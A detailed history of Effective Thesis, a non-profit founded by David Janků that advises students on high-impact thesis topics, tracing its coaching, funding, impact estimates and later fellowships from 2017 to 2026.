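# Effective Thesis: its founding by David Janků and its history, 2017–2026

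## A volunteer project in the Czech effective altruism community, 2017–2020

Effective Thesis is a non-profit that helps university students choose thesis topics, and the research careers that may follow, to do as much good as possible. David Janků started it in mid-2017 as a volunteer project within the Czech effective altruism community and led it for about six years. By its own count, the organisation has since directly supported more than 2,000 students.

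Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, and to act on them. Effective altruists spend much of their effort comparing problems, and they call the broad problems they prioritise cause areas, such as animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety (technical research on making AI systems behave as intended and not cause serious harm). They compare careers in the same way, as well as donations. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation in the movement, helps people look for careers that do the most good, and Effective Thesis acknowledges it as an influence.

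Members of a local group linked to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, set up the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) in the second half of 2016. Their first project, a conference in Prague with over 100 participants, raised the membership from about five to about fifteen. Low Czech wages shaped their strategy for 2017. A philosophy professor in Prague might earn as little as $18,000 a year, so members could not give much money away, but the association could offer the wider effective altruism movement skilled research and organising at low cost. The members also worried that a club devoted only to its own growth would not look serious, so they chose two lines of practical work to go with the recruiting. One was assessing the impact of charities, which stalled after the team leader left. The other was steering academic research towards important problems, and Effective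 Thesis was CZEA's second attempt at this. The first was an AI safety workshop planned for the summer of 2017, but the senior academics CZEA approached were too busy to act as partners, and the organiser turned to other events.

### The founding idea

Jan Kulveit of CZEA suggested steering research by promoting thesis topics that matter to effective altruists. Janků managed the project and did most of the work. Daniel Hnyk did the programming and David Horák the copywriting, with help from other volunteers. These credits come from Janků and Kulveit, who published the first public review of the project on 31 May 2018. Janků has said the project began in June 2017, while Effective Thesis gives July on its website. The review describes almost a year of work, which fits either month.

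Most European universities require a dissertation for every degree. Students spend hundreds or thousands of hours on it, a supervisor advises them, and a committee reads and marks the result. In the founders' experience, most students struggle to find a topic. The argument for the project was that a little help in choosing one might redirect a great deal of work that universities already pay for, at almost no cost to EA funders. Janků and Kulveit hoped this would produce extra research in EA cause areas, change the direction of students' lives at a crucial point, and introduce supervisors and committee members to EA ideas through their students' work.

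CZEA's organisers thought the choice of topic often shapes a researcher's long-term path. They also expected EA research institutes to find hiring easier if candidates had already written a thesis in the field. This claim about careers is much harder to check than the claim about hours, because it takes years to find out whether a student who writes a master's thesis on pandemics goes on to work on them.

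### A website of topics

In the project's first version, EA organisations supplied the topics. The volunteers built a website that explained why some problems matter more than others and let students filter topics by discipline and interest. Each topic had a profile with a description, a case for its importance and some sources to start from. The organisations also agreed to advise students who picked their topics, partly to keep the work useful to themselves and partly to motivate the students.

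After almost a year, 12 students were working on topics from the site. Janků and Kulveit expected each to spend 200 to 300 hours on the thesis, or 2,400 to 3,600 hours of research in all. The budget up to then was £5,400, most or all of it from a private donor, Greg Colbourn. Dividing it by 12, Janků and Kulveit estimated the cost at roughly £450 per "trajectory change".

The sum is correct, but it covers only cash. The team had also put about 1,500 hours into the project, or 125 hours per student. At an arbitrary £10 an hour, that time would raise the cost per student by £1,250, to £1,700. The team worked about one hour for every two hours of student research it expected to redirect. Some of this was start-up work, since the website took a large share of the time and later students could use it too. "Trajectory change" is also a generous name for what the 12 students had done by then. Only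 two of those interviewed had finished their dissertations. Both had worked on AI safety and were looking for jobs in the field. They had also consulted 80,000 Hours and been in touch with other EA organisations, so the founders could not say how much of the change was due to their project.

The founders gave several reasons why the model did not work. Some of the top EA research organisations were too short of time to propose topics, so the list reflected which organisations had answered rather than which topics mattered most. It leaned towards wild animal suffering because the organisation in that field had been unusually helpful. Many of the topics were interesting but too hard to make progress on in a master's or even a doctoral thesis, and for many others a student would have had trouble finding a supervisor. Most students had never written a dissertation and did not know the research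 landscape, so they could not easily choose well from a list.

Few students saw the list of topics. Google gave the project up to $10,000 a month in free search advertising, and the marketing company Brainlabs managed the account without charge. After several months, the advertisements had not brought in any students who wanted to work on one of the topics. Posts in EA Facebook groups and word of mouth worked better. The volunteers also hoped that the blogs ranking highest in searches for advice on choosing a thesis topic would link to the site if asked, since those blogs offered no topics of their own.

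One commenter on the review disagreed with its verdict on lists, having used a list of topics while supervising undergraduate economics dissertations at Essex and Exeter and thought it worked well. The commenter saw most promise in applied questions tied to particular data, such as cost-effectiveness analyses or re-analyses of existing trials, because EA organisations have more questions and data than staff and can ignore a weak result. This is a fair point against giving up on lists altogether, but it fits students who want to do useful applied work better than those choosing a field for a research career, and Janků increasingly cared about the second group.

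### Coaching, step by step

Kulveit also suggested replacing the list with individual advice for each student, which the project called Thesis Topic Coaching. The review of May 2018 put the funding gap for that year at about $12,000. In August 2018 Janků received an EA Grant to test the new design. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, had run the EA Grants programme since 2017 and usually gave under $60,000 at a time to individuals and start-up projects (Ross, *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program*).

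Students applied through a form that asked about their country, degree, career plans and involvement in EA. If Janků thought he could help, he looked for a coach who knew the broader field and introduced them. The coaches were volunteers, usually researchers from the EA community, and most had a single call of about an hour with each student. One philosophy student came with three ideas in global priorities research, the study of which problems deserve the most resources, and the coach helped him decide which best suited his situation. After the coaching, Janků held what he called impact interviews, asking students what Effective Thesis had changed. He planned to follow up again six to twelve months after the coaching, when they would have finished their theses.

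Demand rose immediately, from 12 students in the project's first year to 111 applications from 22 countries in five months. This was partly because Janků had switched from online advertising to EA conferences and student groups, and 80,000 Hours had mentioned the project in a post. About a third of the applications were weak or outside what he could help with, another third of the applicants stopped replying, and the rest used the advice and gave an interview.

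These students rated the project's usefulness at about 7.3 out of 10 on average and attributed about half of the change in their plans to it. Both figures come from roughly 37 people who had stayed to the end and were speaking to the project's founder. The average leaves out students who gave up because the coaching didn't help them. Janků also recognized that a student might have heard equally good advice from a professor a month later, but would credit Effective Thesis for giving it first. In his own estimates, he therefore gave less weight to cases in which a student had mainly valued career tips or help with an existing idea.

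The interviews also showed that about a third of the students valued general advice on a research direction, a third advice on academic careers, and a third help with a topic they had thought of themselves. The most common reason coaching did not have a larger effect was that the coach's suggestions were not specific enough. Janků stopped promoting specific topics on the website and described promising directions for each discipline instead, but he still believed that specific topics would do most to raise the project's impact if he could find a way to deliver them.

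Getting the students' research used, one of the founding aims, became less of a priority in the same period. In 2019 a reader asked whether anyone had used the research, and said that this had seemed to be the point. Janků answered that most of the theses were unfinished, and that he had given direct use a lower priority over the past year. A thesis took about seven months on average and sometimes two years, and many organisations did not seem ready to use the results. He now put more weight on what students learned and where they worked afterwards. The project had first been pitched as a source of cheap extra research, but the pitch was now mainly about careers, where success took longer and was harder to measure.

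### The results for 2019

The project received 173 applications in 2019. Janků turned down 92 applicants (53%) because he could not help them or their applications were very weak. Another 14 (8%) stopped communicating, and 67 (39%) used the coaching and gave an impact interview. Far fewer students stopped communicating after applying than in the first five months, but Janků turned down a larger share. The two sets of figures overlap in January 2019, so adding them would count some students twice.

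The EA Meta Fund's *July 2019* (2019) explains why the fund, which supported projects that serve the EA community, paid Effective Thesis $10,000 in August 2019. The grant was the smallest of nine in a round worth $466,000. The fund's managers liked that one to three hours of a researcher's time might influence the 300 hours that an average student spends on a thesis. They were impressed that Janků had recruited 44 coaches, with room for at least twice as many students, since good coaches with spare time are usually the hardest thing for such a project to find. They labelled the grant experimental, meaning that they expected to gain more from learning whether the idea worked than from its direct effects.

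One of the project's successes was a student with an honours degree in pure mathematics from the University of Sydney, where her average mark was 96.6 out of 100. She had already published an academic paper and asked for help in deciding what to do next. The project gave her reading on AI safety and global priorities research and introduced her to people at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, including the economist Philip Trammell. She tried some AI safety research, found global priorities research more exciting, and decided to take a postgraduate degree in economics to enter that field. She said there was about an 80% chance that she would have stayed in pure mathematics without Effective Thesis. In her view, the coaching helped mainly by forcing her to spend a long time thinking about her options.

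If her estimate is right, the project caused most of a large change in the plans of a very able person. But she was estimating what she would otherwise have done, and by then she had changed only her plans and had not yet produced research in the new field that could be judged. Other cases were more mixed. A PhD student in environmental science began working with ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and put the chance that he would have found similarly valuable work anyway at about 30%. A medical student chose biosecurity after coaching and attracted more than $50,000 for a thesis on deaths from influenza, but he had planned the fellowship behind it before he contacted the project. Janků recorded the project's help with a law student's choice of topic as "counterfactually 40 %". A reader asked whether this meant a 40% chance of the same topic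 without help or something else, a reasonable question because the two readings could imply opposite conclusions about how much the help mattered.

### Why Janků expected most of the value from a few students

Janků had scored each case from the first months of coaching on how good the student's change of plan was and how much of it Effective Thesis had caused. After plotting the results, he judged that they probably followed a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few very large ones make up much of the total. This is plausible because a case scores highly only if the change was important and the project caused most of it, and few cases meet both conditions. The best cases were people who already meant to become researchers and had changed subject mainly because of the coaching.

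The evidence for that exact shape is thin, since it comes from a few dozen cases that one person scored on his own scale. The weaker claim that a handful of students matter much more than the rest does not depend on that shape, and the managers of the EA Meta Fund also accepted it. That claim changed how Janků judged the project. An average rating of 7.3 is a poor measure of impact if the average student hardly matters, and in his report on 2019, published in June 2020, he put the best case studies before the aggregate figures.

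It also changed whom he wanted to reach. In mid-2020 he argued for focusing on students seriously considering a research career, and on the choice of a PhD topic, because a doctorate takes more time than a master's thesis and makes it difficult to change fields later. In 2019 he had planned to keep recruiting in the EA community, since its members seemed to benefit most from coaching. A year later he thought that people deeply involved in EA could get similar advice from their friends, and that the project would make more difference to those on the edge of the movement or outside it. He was especially interested in talented students in non-English-speaking countries who had not gone to the famous British and American universities.

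Janků acknowledged that Effective Thesis gave students neither money nor supervision for their research, as a foundation or an institute would. He argued that information and encouragement might be enough to change what researchers work on, because governments pay most of them and leave them fairly free to choose their subject. He did not know how far supervisors and faculty rules narrowed that freedom for students. After two years of coaching, he was also unsure whether help with a topic was what students most needed.

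### The attempted handover

By June 2020 Janků was looking for collaborators and money. He estimated the funding gap at about $20,000 for 2020 and another $40,000 for 2021, which would have paid for one to one and a half full-time staff and the website. He first received $20,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, formerly the EA Meta Fund. *Off-Cycle Grants 2020* (2020), the fund's report, lists a payout date of 1 September 2020. The fund's managers called it an exit grant. They thought well of much of the project, but had come to believe that a network of volunteers might run it better than a single full-time manager. The money gave Janků six months either to shrink Effective Thesis to a volunteer project or to find other funders.

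Janků found another funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $15,000 for Effective Thesis from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives mostly to work on existential risk. This brought the three grants of 2019 and 2020 to $45,000, on top of the earlier EA Grant. The wiki entry *Effective Thesis* (2022) on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, gives a total of nearly $250,000 from EA Funds, but almost all of that is a single grant from 2021, and the entry omits the exit grant. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) explained the 2021 grant in *May-August 2021* and noted that the project had run for several years on "fairly little funding".

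On 25 November 2020 Janků announced that it was time for him to move to another role and advertised for a new manager. He did not mention the fund's decision, though the timing suggests it played a part. The new manager would take over a team of three volunteers, who each worked 10 to 15 hours a week, and about four volunteer web developers, who helped when needed. One of the three coached new students and collected their feedback. The other two, both recent recruits, looked after the online student community and the web design. The manager would work at least 20 hours a week for $1,450 a month before tax, or about $17 an hour. Janků had secured the salary for 11 months. After that the manager would have to raise money for the whole team, with Janků as an adviser.

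He later closed the applications with a note that the hiring was almost complete, but the handover did not take place. On 13 May 2021 he advertised for a project manager again, at the same monthly pay, guaranteed for only six months. This time the manager would co-lead the project with him, focusing on execution while he focused on strategy. He named no successor from the first search and gave no reason for staying. The terms of the first offer may partly explain why he stayed, since he was asking for someone with an owner's commitment who would accept a half-time wage and then raise the money to keep paying everyone.

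## Paid staff and new services, 2021–2022

Janků's search for a co-leader in May 2021 led to three hires. A second project manager, a head of coaching and a content manager joined him in June, together equivalent to about two full-time staff. Effective Thesis had offered the content manager $500 to $800 a month for about ten hours a week, so that Janků could think less about the website. On 30 July it was advertising for a head of coaching again, at $1,700 to $2,300 a month for 20 hours a week. By November two people shared that job, one managing the coaching and the other developing it, with three volunteer coaches under them.

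The money to expand came from one grant, which Daniel and colleagues list as $239,200 from the EA Infrastructure Fund. It was over five times the three grants of 2019 and 2020 combined, and was meant to cover a year's costs, including salaries for three full-time-equivalent staff. Michael Aird, the guest manager who assessed the application, called the organisation's impact to date "decent but not amazing". He thought its record was reasonable for such a low budget, and said that any further support would depend on its progress with this money. The fund did not publish an assessment of that progress. Barnes and Zhang (2023) explain in *June 2023* that the fund was short of staff and stopped writing regular reports after the one for late 2021, leaving a public database with basic information on each grant.

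The date of the grant varies between sources. Janků wrote that he received it in July 2021, a secondary listing gives October, and the fund's page lists a payout date of 8 November. The fund made its decisions between May and August, and the November date applies to the whole batch of grants. Janků recalled a tight budget for the first three months of the spending year that began on 1 July, so he probably learned of the grant in July and had the money by about October.

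Effective Thesis seems to have had no legal entity of its own when Jaan Tallinn made his grant in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a charity or university that would receive the money for every other grantee, but lists "N/A" for Effective Thesis. By mid-2022 the team had set up its own legal entity, a Czech non-profit.

By then Effective Thesis had six paid staff, equivalent to about four full-time employees (FTE), and four volunteers who added a quarter of an FTE. The paid staff were a director, a communications director, a content manager, a head of coaching, a community manager and someone to run a newsletter. Some were also studying for a master's or a PhD, and some had previously used the service. Over the year the organisation spent $143,367 on salaries and $15,545 on everything else. Paid staff averaged 2.65 FTE, so salaries came to about $54,000 per full-time post. In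 2020 Janků had offered his successor only a half-time wage.

### Five new services

Coaching dealt mainly with the choice of topic, but students also had trouble finding supervisors, funding and people to talk to. Between October 2021 and March 2022 the team added services for these needs, as well as a prize. Much of the evidence on how well these additions worked comes from a survey of 549 people in June and July 2022, to which 97 (about 18%) replied.

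The supervisor database listed academics who might supervise theses in the research directions that Effective Thesis recommended. The organisation advised students on how to approach these academics but did not introduce them. Coached students got access automatically, and Effective Thesis gave access to 59 of the 87 other people who asked for it. Of the 25 users who answered the survey, one had found a PhD supervisor in the database and another a general mentor. Janků called this weak result "striking" because finding supervisors was the database's whole purpose. The organisers of summer research fellowships on existential risk in Cambridge, Stanford and Switzerland had more success, finding between 5% and 30% of the mentors they needed there.

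The newsletter did better. It listed internships, jobs, scholarships and similar openings for people at the start of a research career, and had 293 subscribers by the summer. About half of the 47 who answered the survey had used something in it. Some won fellowships or funding, and one got a job at the Global Priorities Institute. Two-thirds said they had not heard of most of the openings anywhere else, which surprised Janků, because other newsletters carried similar content. These answers come from 16% of subscribers, and nearly half of all subscribers opened no links between February and June.

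The PhD funding database listed 53 funding sources, and visitors clicked on them 251 times. Eight survey respondents had applied to one of the sources, and most of them thought they would have heard of it anyway. The team also asked the funders with the most clicks, who reported that at least seven applicants had learned of them through Effective Thesis and that three of those received money. In his summary, Janků credited the database with helping at least four people, and possibly seven or more, get funding they would not otherwise have known about or applied for. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the applicants' survey answers.

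In March 2022 Effective Thesis opened an online community, because about a fifth of students had said that meeting people with similar interests had helped them most. The community soon had 168 active members, although only 36% of members had ever posted. Most of the 37 members who answered a survey had made no new connections there, but some said it made them feel less lonely in their work.

The Exceptional Research Award offered $1,000 for the best student theses in the recommended directions and $100 for commended ones. Janků reported 35 submissions in *Exceptional Research Award by Effective Thesis (ETERA)*. Outside experts reviewed 25 of them without knowing who had written them, and the team chose six main winners and four commended ones. Half of the ten had never used the organisation's services, so the award brought in new people, but other effective altruists already knew several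 of them. Both undergraduate winners were working at the Global Priorities Institute.

The reviews also gave the organisation a rare chance to compare coached and uncoached students. Coached students scored higher on how much their work might advance the field and improve the world, and lower on rigour and novelty. Janků thought this might mean that coaching leads to better topics, but called the evidence indirect. The evidence is also weak because each reviewer scored a single thesis, and several complained that they had nothing to compare it with. Students who seek advice on doing good with a thesis also probably care more about impact to begin with.

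The award was also meant to draw students towards the recommended topics, but there is little sign that it did. Four of the 12 entrants who gave feedback said that Effective Thesis had influenced their choice of topic, but they might have meant the coaching or the website rather than the prize. Theses submitted from January 2021 were eligible, ten months before Effective Thesis announced the prize, so some entrants had finished before they could have heard of it.

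### How much the organisation grew

Janků reported 501 new applicants in the year to June 2022, a rise of 188% on 2020. However, the 501 people had applied for any of the services, while the 174 applications in the earlier period were for coaching alone. Coaching applications rose by 69%, to 294. Most of the remaining growth came from people who wanted only the newsletter or the supervisor list, which take far less student and staff time than coaching.

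It is also unclear which period the 174 applications cover. Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021) dates them to the calendar year 2020, whereas Janků's 2022 report dates them to between June 2020 and June 2021. The base was low in either case, because Janků had done very little outreach in 2020 owing to the changes in the organisation. He expected applications to at least double once he started again. The 69% rise was substantial but fell short of that forecast.

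Visits to the website grew faster. It had 18,723 new visitors over the year, up 81%, and about a quarter stayed for more than a minute.

Janků had hoped to reach talented students outside the effective altruism (EA) movement. His team interviewed community organisers and researchers from 26 non-English-speaking countries and collected almost 500 contacts who might tell others about the organisation. Applicants came from a wider range of countries than effective altruists generally, with 45% from the five countries where the movement is largest, compared with 69% of the movement's members. But around 60% of users were already considerably engaged with EA, and EA channels brought in at least half of the coaching applicants. Janků acknowledged that the organisation was mainly an internal service for the EA community.

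Applicants new to EA were also harder to help. In the 2021 evaluation, Effective Thesis found that 47% of applicants who had never heard of EA dropped out before their first call, compared with 26% of all applicants. None of the applicants new to EA were among its best cases.

### From nine cases to 135

Janků still expected a small number of students to account for most of the value, so he built his 2022 evaluation around the people whose expected impact the organisation thought it had raised most, whom he now called high-impact cases. Staff found candidates through the survey and their own contacts, and by searching lists of prize-winners and fellows for past users. They nominated people based on how much each person credited Effective Thesis and how promising that person's research career looked. A short-term case was someone who had made an immediate gain, such as a new research focus,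 a mentor or a grant. It became a long-term case if the effect was still visible nine months or more after graduation, which was usually at least a year after Effective Thesis had helped.

The team added 15 new cases, compared with 11 the year before. Janků estimated the whole year's impact from nine short-term cases, all people who had applied in the year to June 2022. He multiplied the nine by five because about one in five engaged users had answered the survey, and by three because only a third of the people helped that year had reached their thesis deadline. This gave 135 short-term cases. Of 36 earlier short-term cases, 19 (53%) had become long-term ones, and he applied the same rate to the 135 to get 71. The year's spending was about $160,000, or roughly $2,250 per long-term case.

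The total is implausible. It would make almost half of the year's 294 coaching applicants high-impact cases, although the evaluation assumes that such cases are rare. Only 24% of the students the organisation coached had been put in touch with an expert. Even if every applicant had received coaching, that would be about 70 people, so around half of the supposed cases would have had no contact with an expert.

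Multiplying by five assumes that people who did not answer the survey were as likely to be high-impact cases as those who did. In the 2021 evaluation, when Effective Thesis received 44 replies to about 104 feedback forms, Janků had instead guessed that there was "little impact hidden in the non-responding cases". That guess was more natural, because a student whose career has just changed direction has more reason to fill in a form than one who had a single forgettable call. In 2022 he made some allowance for this by using the response rate among engaged users, but that raised the rate only from 18% to 21.6%.

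The multiplier should be a good deal smaller than three. Janků's reason for it was that students receive the form when their thesis is due, so two-thirds of them had not yet had a chance to report anything. But the 2022 survey went to everyone who had used a service that year, whether or not they had finished. Of the 72 coaching applicants who answered, 40 had not yet submitted a thesis, so these students had already been able to report. Some allowance is still fair, because a student halfway through a thesis may not yet know what the advice was worth.

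The 53% conversion rate is a little high too. Janků included five people who had never been on the short-term list and came to the team's attention only because they had done well. Of the 31 who had been on the list, 15 (48%) became long-term cases. The difference barely affects the sum. A bigger problem is that those 31 were the best cases the staff had seen in four years, and there is no particular reason to expect people the staff have never heard from to do as well.

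The table keeps Janků's conversion rate and varies only the two multipliers.

| Adjustment to the nine observed cases | Short-term cases | Long-term cases | Cost per long-term case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as Janků calculated | 135 | 71 | $2,250 |
| Non-response only (×5) | 45 | 24 | $6,700 |
| Unfinished theses only (×3) | 27 | 14 | $11,200 |
| Neither | 9 | 5 | $33,700 |

The first row is almost certainly too optimistic, and the last is too pessimistic because the survey must have missed someone. Spending around $10,000 to produce a lasting change in a researcher's career could still be a good use of money, if the change is real and would not have happened anyway.

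That second condition is the hardest to check because the evaluation has no comparison group and relies on students' own estimates of what they would have done otherwise. One high-impact case was a master's student in logic and computer science who was already interested in AI alignment before the coaching. The student won a research fellowship that the coach had suggested, and estimated an 80% chance of not finding such opportunities elsewhere. Another, Koen Schoenmakers, chose his undergraduate philosophy topic from an agenda on the website. He later worked on biosecurity at Stanford and thought that knowing of the lab through Effective Thesis had probably helped him in the interviews. He also said the impact was hard to evaluate because he did not know who would otherwise have got the place. He has since accepted a PhD offer in moral psychology.

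Janků acknowledged some of this, writing that 135 was perhaps "still a bit inflated" because people who had been helped were more likely to reply. He left readers to judge by how much. But he also argued that $2,250 was an upper bound on the cost, since the count left out people who used the website and never got in touch. He knew of a few such people, including Karolina Sarek, who found the charity Charity Science Health through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. Such cases suggest that the organisation does some good it cannot trace, but they do not make $2,250 an upper bound, because the traced part may be several times too large.

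### Whether early topics last

Janků estimated that each long-term case led to perhaps a couple of extra years of research on an important problem, and that the benefit was at least ten times the cost. This estimate assumes that a thesis topic influences a researcher's later work. As evidence that researchers seldom move far from their first topic, he cited *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017), which compared the subjects of physicists' early and later papers. The size of the change followed an exponential distribution, with small shifts common and large ones increasingly rare. *Explore with caution* (2019), another study of physicists, found that most change topic but stay within the same broad area.

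So the citation supports persistence, at least among physicists who go on publishing. It is weaker evidence about students, many of whom leave research after one thesis. Jia, Wang and Szymanski also found that scientists are more likely to return to recent subjects than to ones they left long ago, which favours giving advice at the PhD stage rather than to undergraduates.

However, persistence is not evidence that advice works. Physicists may stay in an area because an early choice gave them skills and contacts that would be hard to replace. If so, advice at the right moment could have benefits for decades. Or they may stay because their interests and talents were settled before they chose, in which case a student talked into another field might well return to the first. The publication records would look the same in both cases. Moves of the kind Effective Thesis most wanted, such as from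 pure mathematics to global priorities research, are also unusual in those records. To learn whether advice causes such moves, the organisation would have had to follow similar students who received none.

In the 2021 evaluation, Effective Thesis reported that about a third of respondents saw help with their topic as the main benefit. A year later, coached students rated career advice and new contacts above help with choosing or refining a topic, which Janků found surprising. Eight of the 15 new high-impact cases did mention a change of direction or help with a topic, and eight mentioned jobs, internships or other openings. Contacts and openings can also redirect a career, but the evidence on early topics gives little reason to think they did.

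### Possible harms and the next budget

Janků considered three ways the organisation might do harm. The most direct was bad advice. To guard against it, the team had outside experts comment on its research profiles and vetted the people it introduced to students. It had not yet asked students whether the advice had hurt them, but planned to add the question to the next survey. Janků also worried about crowding out similar projects, and planned to publish what Effective Thesis was doing and where others might be more useful. The third risk was that weak or harmful work would become associated with effective altruism (EA) and damage its reputation, so the organisation promoted particular research directions and gave the EA label less prominence, presenting EA as an optional extra for interested students.

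He put the funding gap for the following year at between $300,000 and $1,366,000. Maintaining the existing services and adding workshops on research skills would cost $316,200, about twice what the organisation had just spent, mainly because it would be paying four full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff for a full year. Expanding every existing service as far as possible would raise the budget to about $650,000 and the staff to nine FTE. The $1,366,000 figure also included new projects, most of which the team had not started, such as an internship programme and small grants for students' research costs. In October 2022 Effective Thesis advertised for a full-time head of coaching, a part-time coach, and people to run its social media, online community and workshops.

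## New leaders, a funding shortage and fellowships, 2023–2026

By March 2023 Effective Thesis had eight employees, two more than in mid-2022. Five worked close to full-time and three about ten hours a week. The eight were based in six countries in Europe and Asia. Six long-term volunteers helped run the newsletter. Janků was leaving, and Effective Thesis advertised for an executive director to replace him, with a salary of $80,000 to $90,000 a year.

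The half-time post Janků had offered a successor in 2020 paid about $17 an hour. The new job was full-time and paid the equivalent of about $38 to $43 an hour. Its salary would equal at least half of Effective Thesis's total spending in the year to June 2022.

The new director would also have more help, because Silvana Hultsch, the managing director, already looked after the team and internal operations. That left the director with strategy, impact evaluation and fundraising. Effective Thesis was still forming a board of directors, which would make the final choice on the advice of Hultsch, the communications director Diwangna Kathuria and Janků. Effective Thesis told candidates that they might have an outsized effect by securing its long-term funding, so it evidently had none yet. But it was planning several staff retreats for the coming year, so it does not seem to have expected to shrink.

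Joël Christoph became director in July 2023, two months after the preferred start date in the advertisement, and stayed until August 2024. The timing suggests that he was hired through the March search, but Effective Thesis has not confirmed this. It has not published the date Janků stepped down either, but its *Meet our team* credits Janků with six years as director, which fits the summer of 2023. An undated European Leadership Network profile describes Christoph as a PhD student in economics at the European University Institute in Italy who had worked on projects for the World Bank and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. It is unclear whether he worked full-time as director alongside his doctorate.

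### Fewer staff and a pause in coaching

At some point in Christoph's 13 months as director, the team was down to three. Effective Thesis' *About us*, a staff page from that time, lists him with Hana McMahon-Cole, the director of content, and Conor Spence, the director of research. Hultsch and Kathuria are absent, and nobody has a coaching title, although the organisation had been trying to hire coaches in October 2022. Effective Thesis does not appear to have said publicly who left, when or why.

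Effective Thesis told students that it had paused its own coaching service "due to funding constraints". Another of its notices, *1-on-1 Coaching*, gives the reason as "capacity constraints". Both are probably true, since a lack of money to pay coaches would also leave it without the capacity to coach.

The undated notices point students to an "AI Thesis Mentor", a chatbot that required a paid ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI first let subscribers build and share custom chatbots in November 2023, so the notices in their present form are probably no older than that, though the pause may have begun earlier. The end of the pause is also hard to date. Some time after leaving the directorship, Christoph posted an appeal for donations on the organisation's behalf and listed "personalized coaching" among its current services. He may have meant the external coaches, or the paused service may have restarted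 for a while.

The shortage of money went well beyond Effective Thesis. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruism lost one of its largest sources of donations. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which had paid for Effective Thesis to expand in 2021, recommended about $11.3 million in grants in 2022. By 2023 Barnes and Zhang described the fund as "significantly funding constrained", and it expected to turn down about $3.5 million of good grants over six months if donations did not recover. In the nine and a half months from mid-June 2023, which cover most of Christoph's time as director, it recommended about $1.7 million, at roughly a fifth of its 2022 monthly rate (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *March 2024*, 2024). Excluding applications that the fund rejected at a glance, the share it accepted fell from 51% in 2022 to 28%.

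For Effective Thesis, funding was especially poor in services and infrastructure, the category that includes coaching. The fund paid out $179,957 in that category in those months, divided among six grants. That was less than Effective Thesis alone had received in 2021, and little more than half of the basic budget Janků had drawn up in 2022.

Neither report mentions Effective Thesis, so it is unclear whether the organisation applied to the fund again and, if so, what answer it got. By the spring of 2024 the fund held about $2.3 million in reserve and was rethinking its strategy, so lack of cash was not its only consideration. It meant to favour communities not tied to a single cause and research on which causes to prioritise. Effective Thesis works across many causes, so the change did not obviously count against it.

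### What replaced the coaching

Effective Thesis' *Apply for coaching* describes the coaching that students could no longer get. It was free and began with a 30-minute session, and many students returned for further sessions. Students who could not get coaching could join a waiting list and read the guides on the website.

They could also use a list of outside coaches and organisations, but these were a poor substitute. One coach specialised in materials science and academic writing, and another helped people get into British universities as undergraduates. AI Safety Quest offered free advice calls on working in AI safety, and Magnify Mentoring found mentors for people from under-represented backgrounds. The list also included a general career coach and a directory of coaches and counsellors, many of whom charged. None of the entries specialised in animal welfare, biosecurity or global priorities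 research, fields in which Effective Thesis had spent years collecting contacts.

The chatbot was available at any hour and could propose as many topics as a student wanted, which might have helped with the earlier complaint that the coaches' suggestions were not specific enough. But it could not vouch for a student to a researcher. It replaced the coaches' help with the topic itself, which coached students in 2022 had rated below new contacts and career advice.

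In his appeal, Christoph proposed hiring more advisers, expanding the organisation's weekly office hours, and translating its main materials for students in low- and middle-income countries. He gave no budget. The translation plan continued Janků's old interest in talented students outside the English-speaking world, but the organisation could hardly serve the students it already had at the time.

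### The pledge and the fellowships

Christine PX Tan later became executive director. Effective Thesis does not give the date or say who led it after Christoph left in August 2024. The programmes it has started since then require more of students than the coaching did.

The first was a pledge that lets any student, from undergraduate to PhD, promise to complete a thesis on one of the world's most pressing problems, even before choosing a topic. Effective Thesis offers those who sign its *Pledge to complete a high-impact thesis* a quarterly check-in on their progress, a community of other students, and the chance to apply for a mentor from its network of experts. They receive a certificate when they submit the thesis, and the organisation considers them for an award based on what the thesis did for their career, for the research problem and for other people they might inspire.

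The pledge is "a statement of intent rather than anything binding", so students can change direction after signing. That makes it easy to sign and cheap to run, which suited an organisation short of money. But a signature is weak evidence that anyone's plans have changed, because signing is so easy and the students most willing to do it were probably going to look for such a topic anyway. The check-ins may be more useful. Janků's evaluation in 2022 depended on the 18% of people who answered a survey, whereas regular contact with everyone who signs could show how many finish, switch topics or drop out. Effective Thesis has not published such figures.

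Two fellowships followed in 2025. Effective Thesis designed the Generalist Fellowship for students still choosing between topics or careers, and planned a cohort for September and October. Fellows learned to compare possible topics and worked backwards from their career goals to steps they could take while writing the thesis. They also built a theory of change for their ideas, a step-by-step account of how the research would lead to some benefit. The fellowship taught much of the same material as the coaching, but gave each student four weeks of structured work, at seven to ten hours a week, instead of a half-hour call.

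The three-month Specialist Fellowship was for students ready to start a project. They applied to work on a specific piece of research that Effective Thesis had vetted, then developed it into a final-year thesis with a mentor. One-to-one mentorship was also available separately.

By 2026 the longer programme had become the Effective Thesis Fellowship, and there was also an eight-week Accelerator, according to *Accelerator and Fellowship*, an AI-generated summary on effective altruism's main website. The Accelerator is for people exploring important problems and possible careers in them, so it looks like a longer version of the Generalist Fellowship, though Effective Thesis has not described it that way.

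Effective Thesis' *Fellowship* describes the 2026 programme, which usually has two or three cohorts a year. Students apply for one or more projects and complete a test task. Those who do well have a call with the Effective Thesis team, and the mentor then interviews the strongest candidates and chooses. Applications for the summer cohort were open from 1 May to 3 June, and work began on 15 July. Fellows work online for eight to ten hours a week over two or three months, agree with their mentors how often to meet, and can ask the Effective Thesis team for help. The programme is free, but fellows are generally unpaid.

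The fellowship takes roughly 70 to 130 hours. Effective Thesis estimates that an undergraduate or master's thesis takes 300 to 600 hours, so the fellowship covers about a tenth to two-fifths of one. Students must do the rest before or after the fellowship, although some fellows and mentors have worked together for more than six months.

### The topic list returns, with mentors

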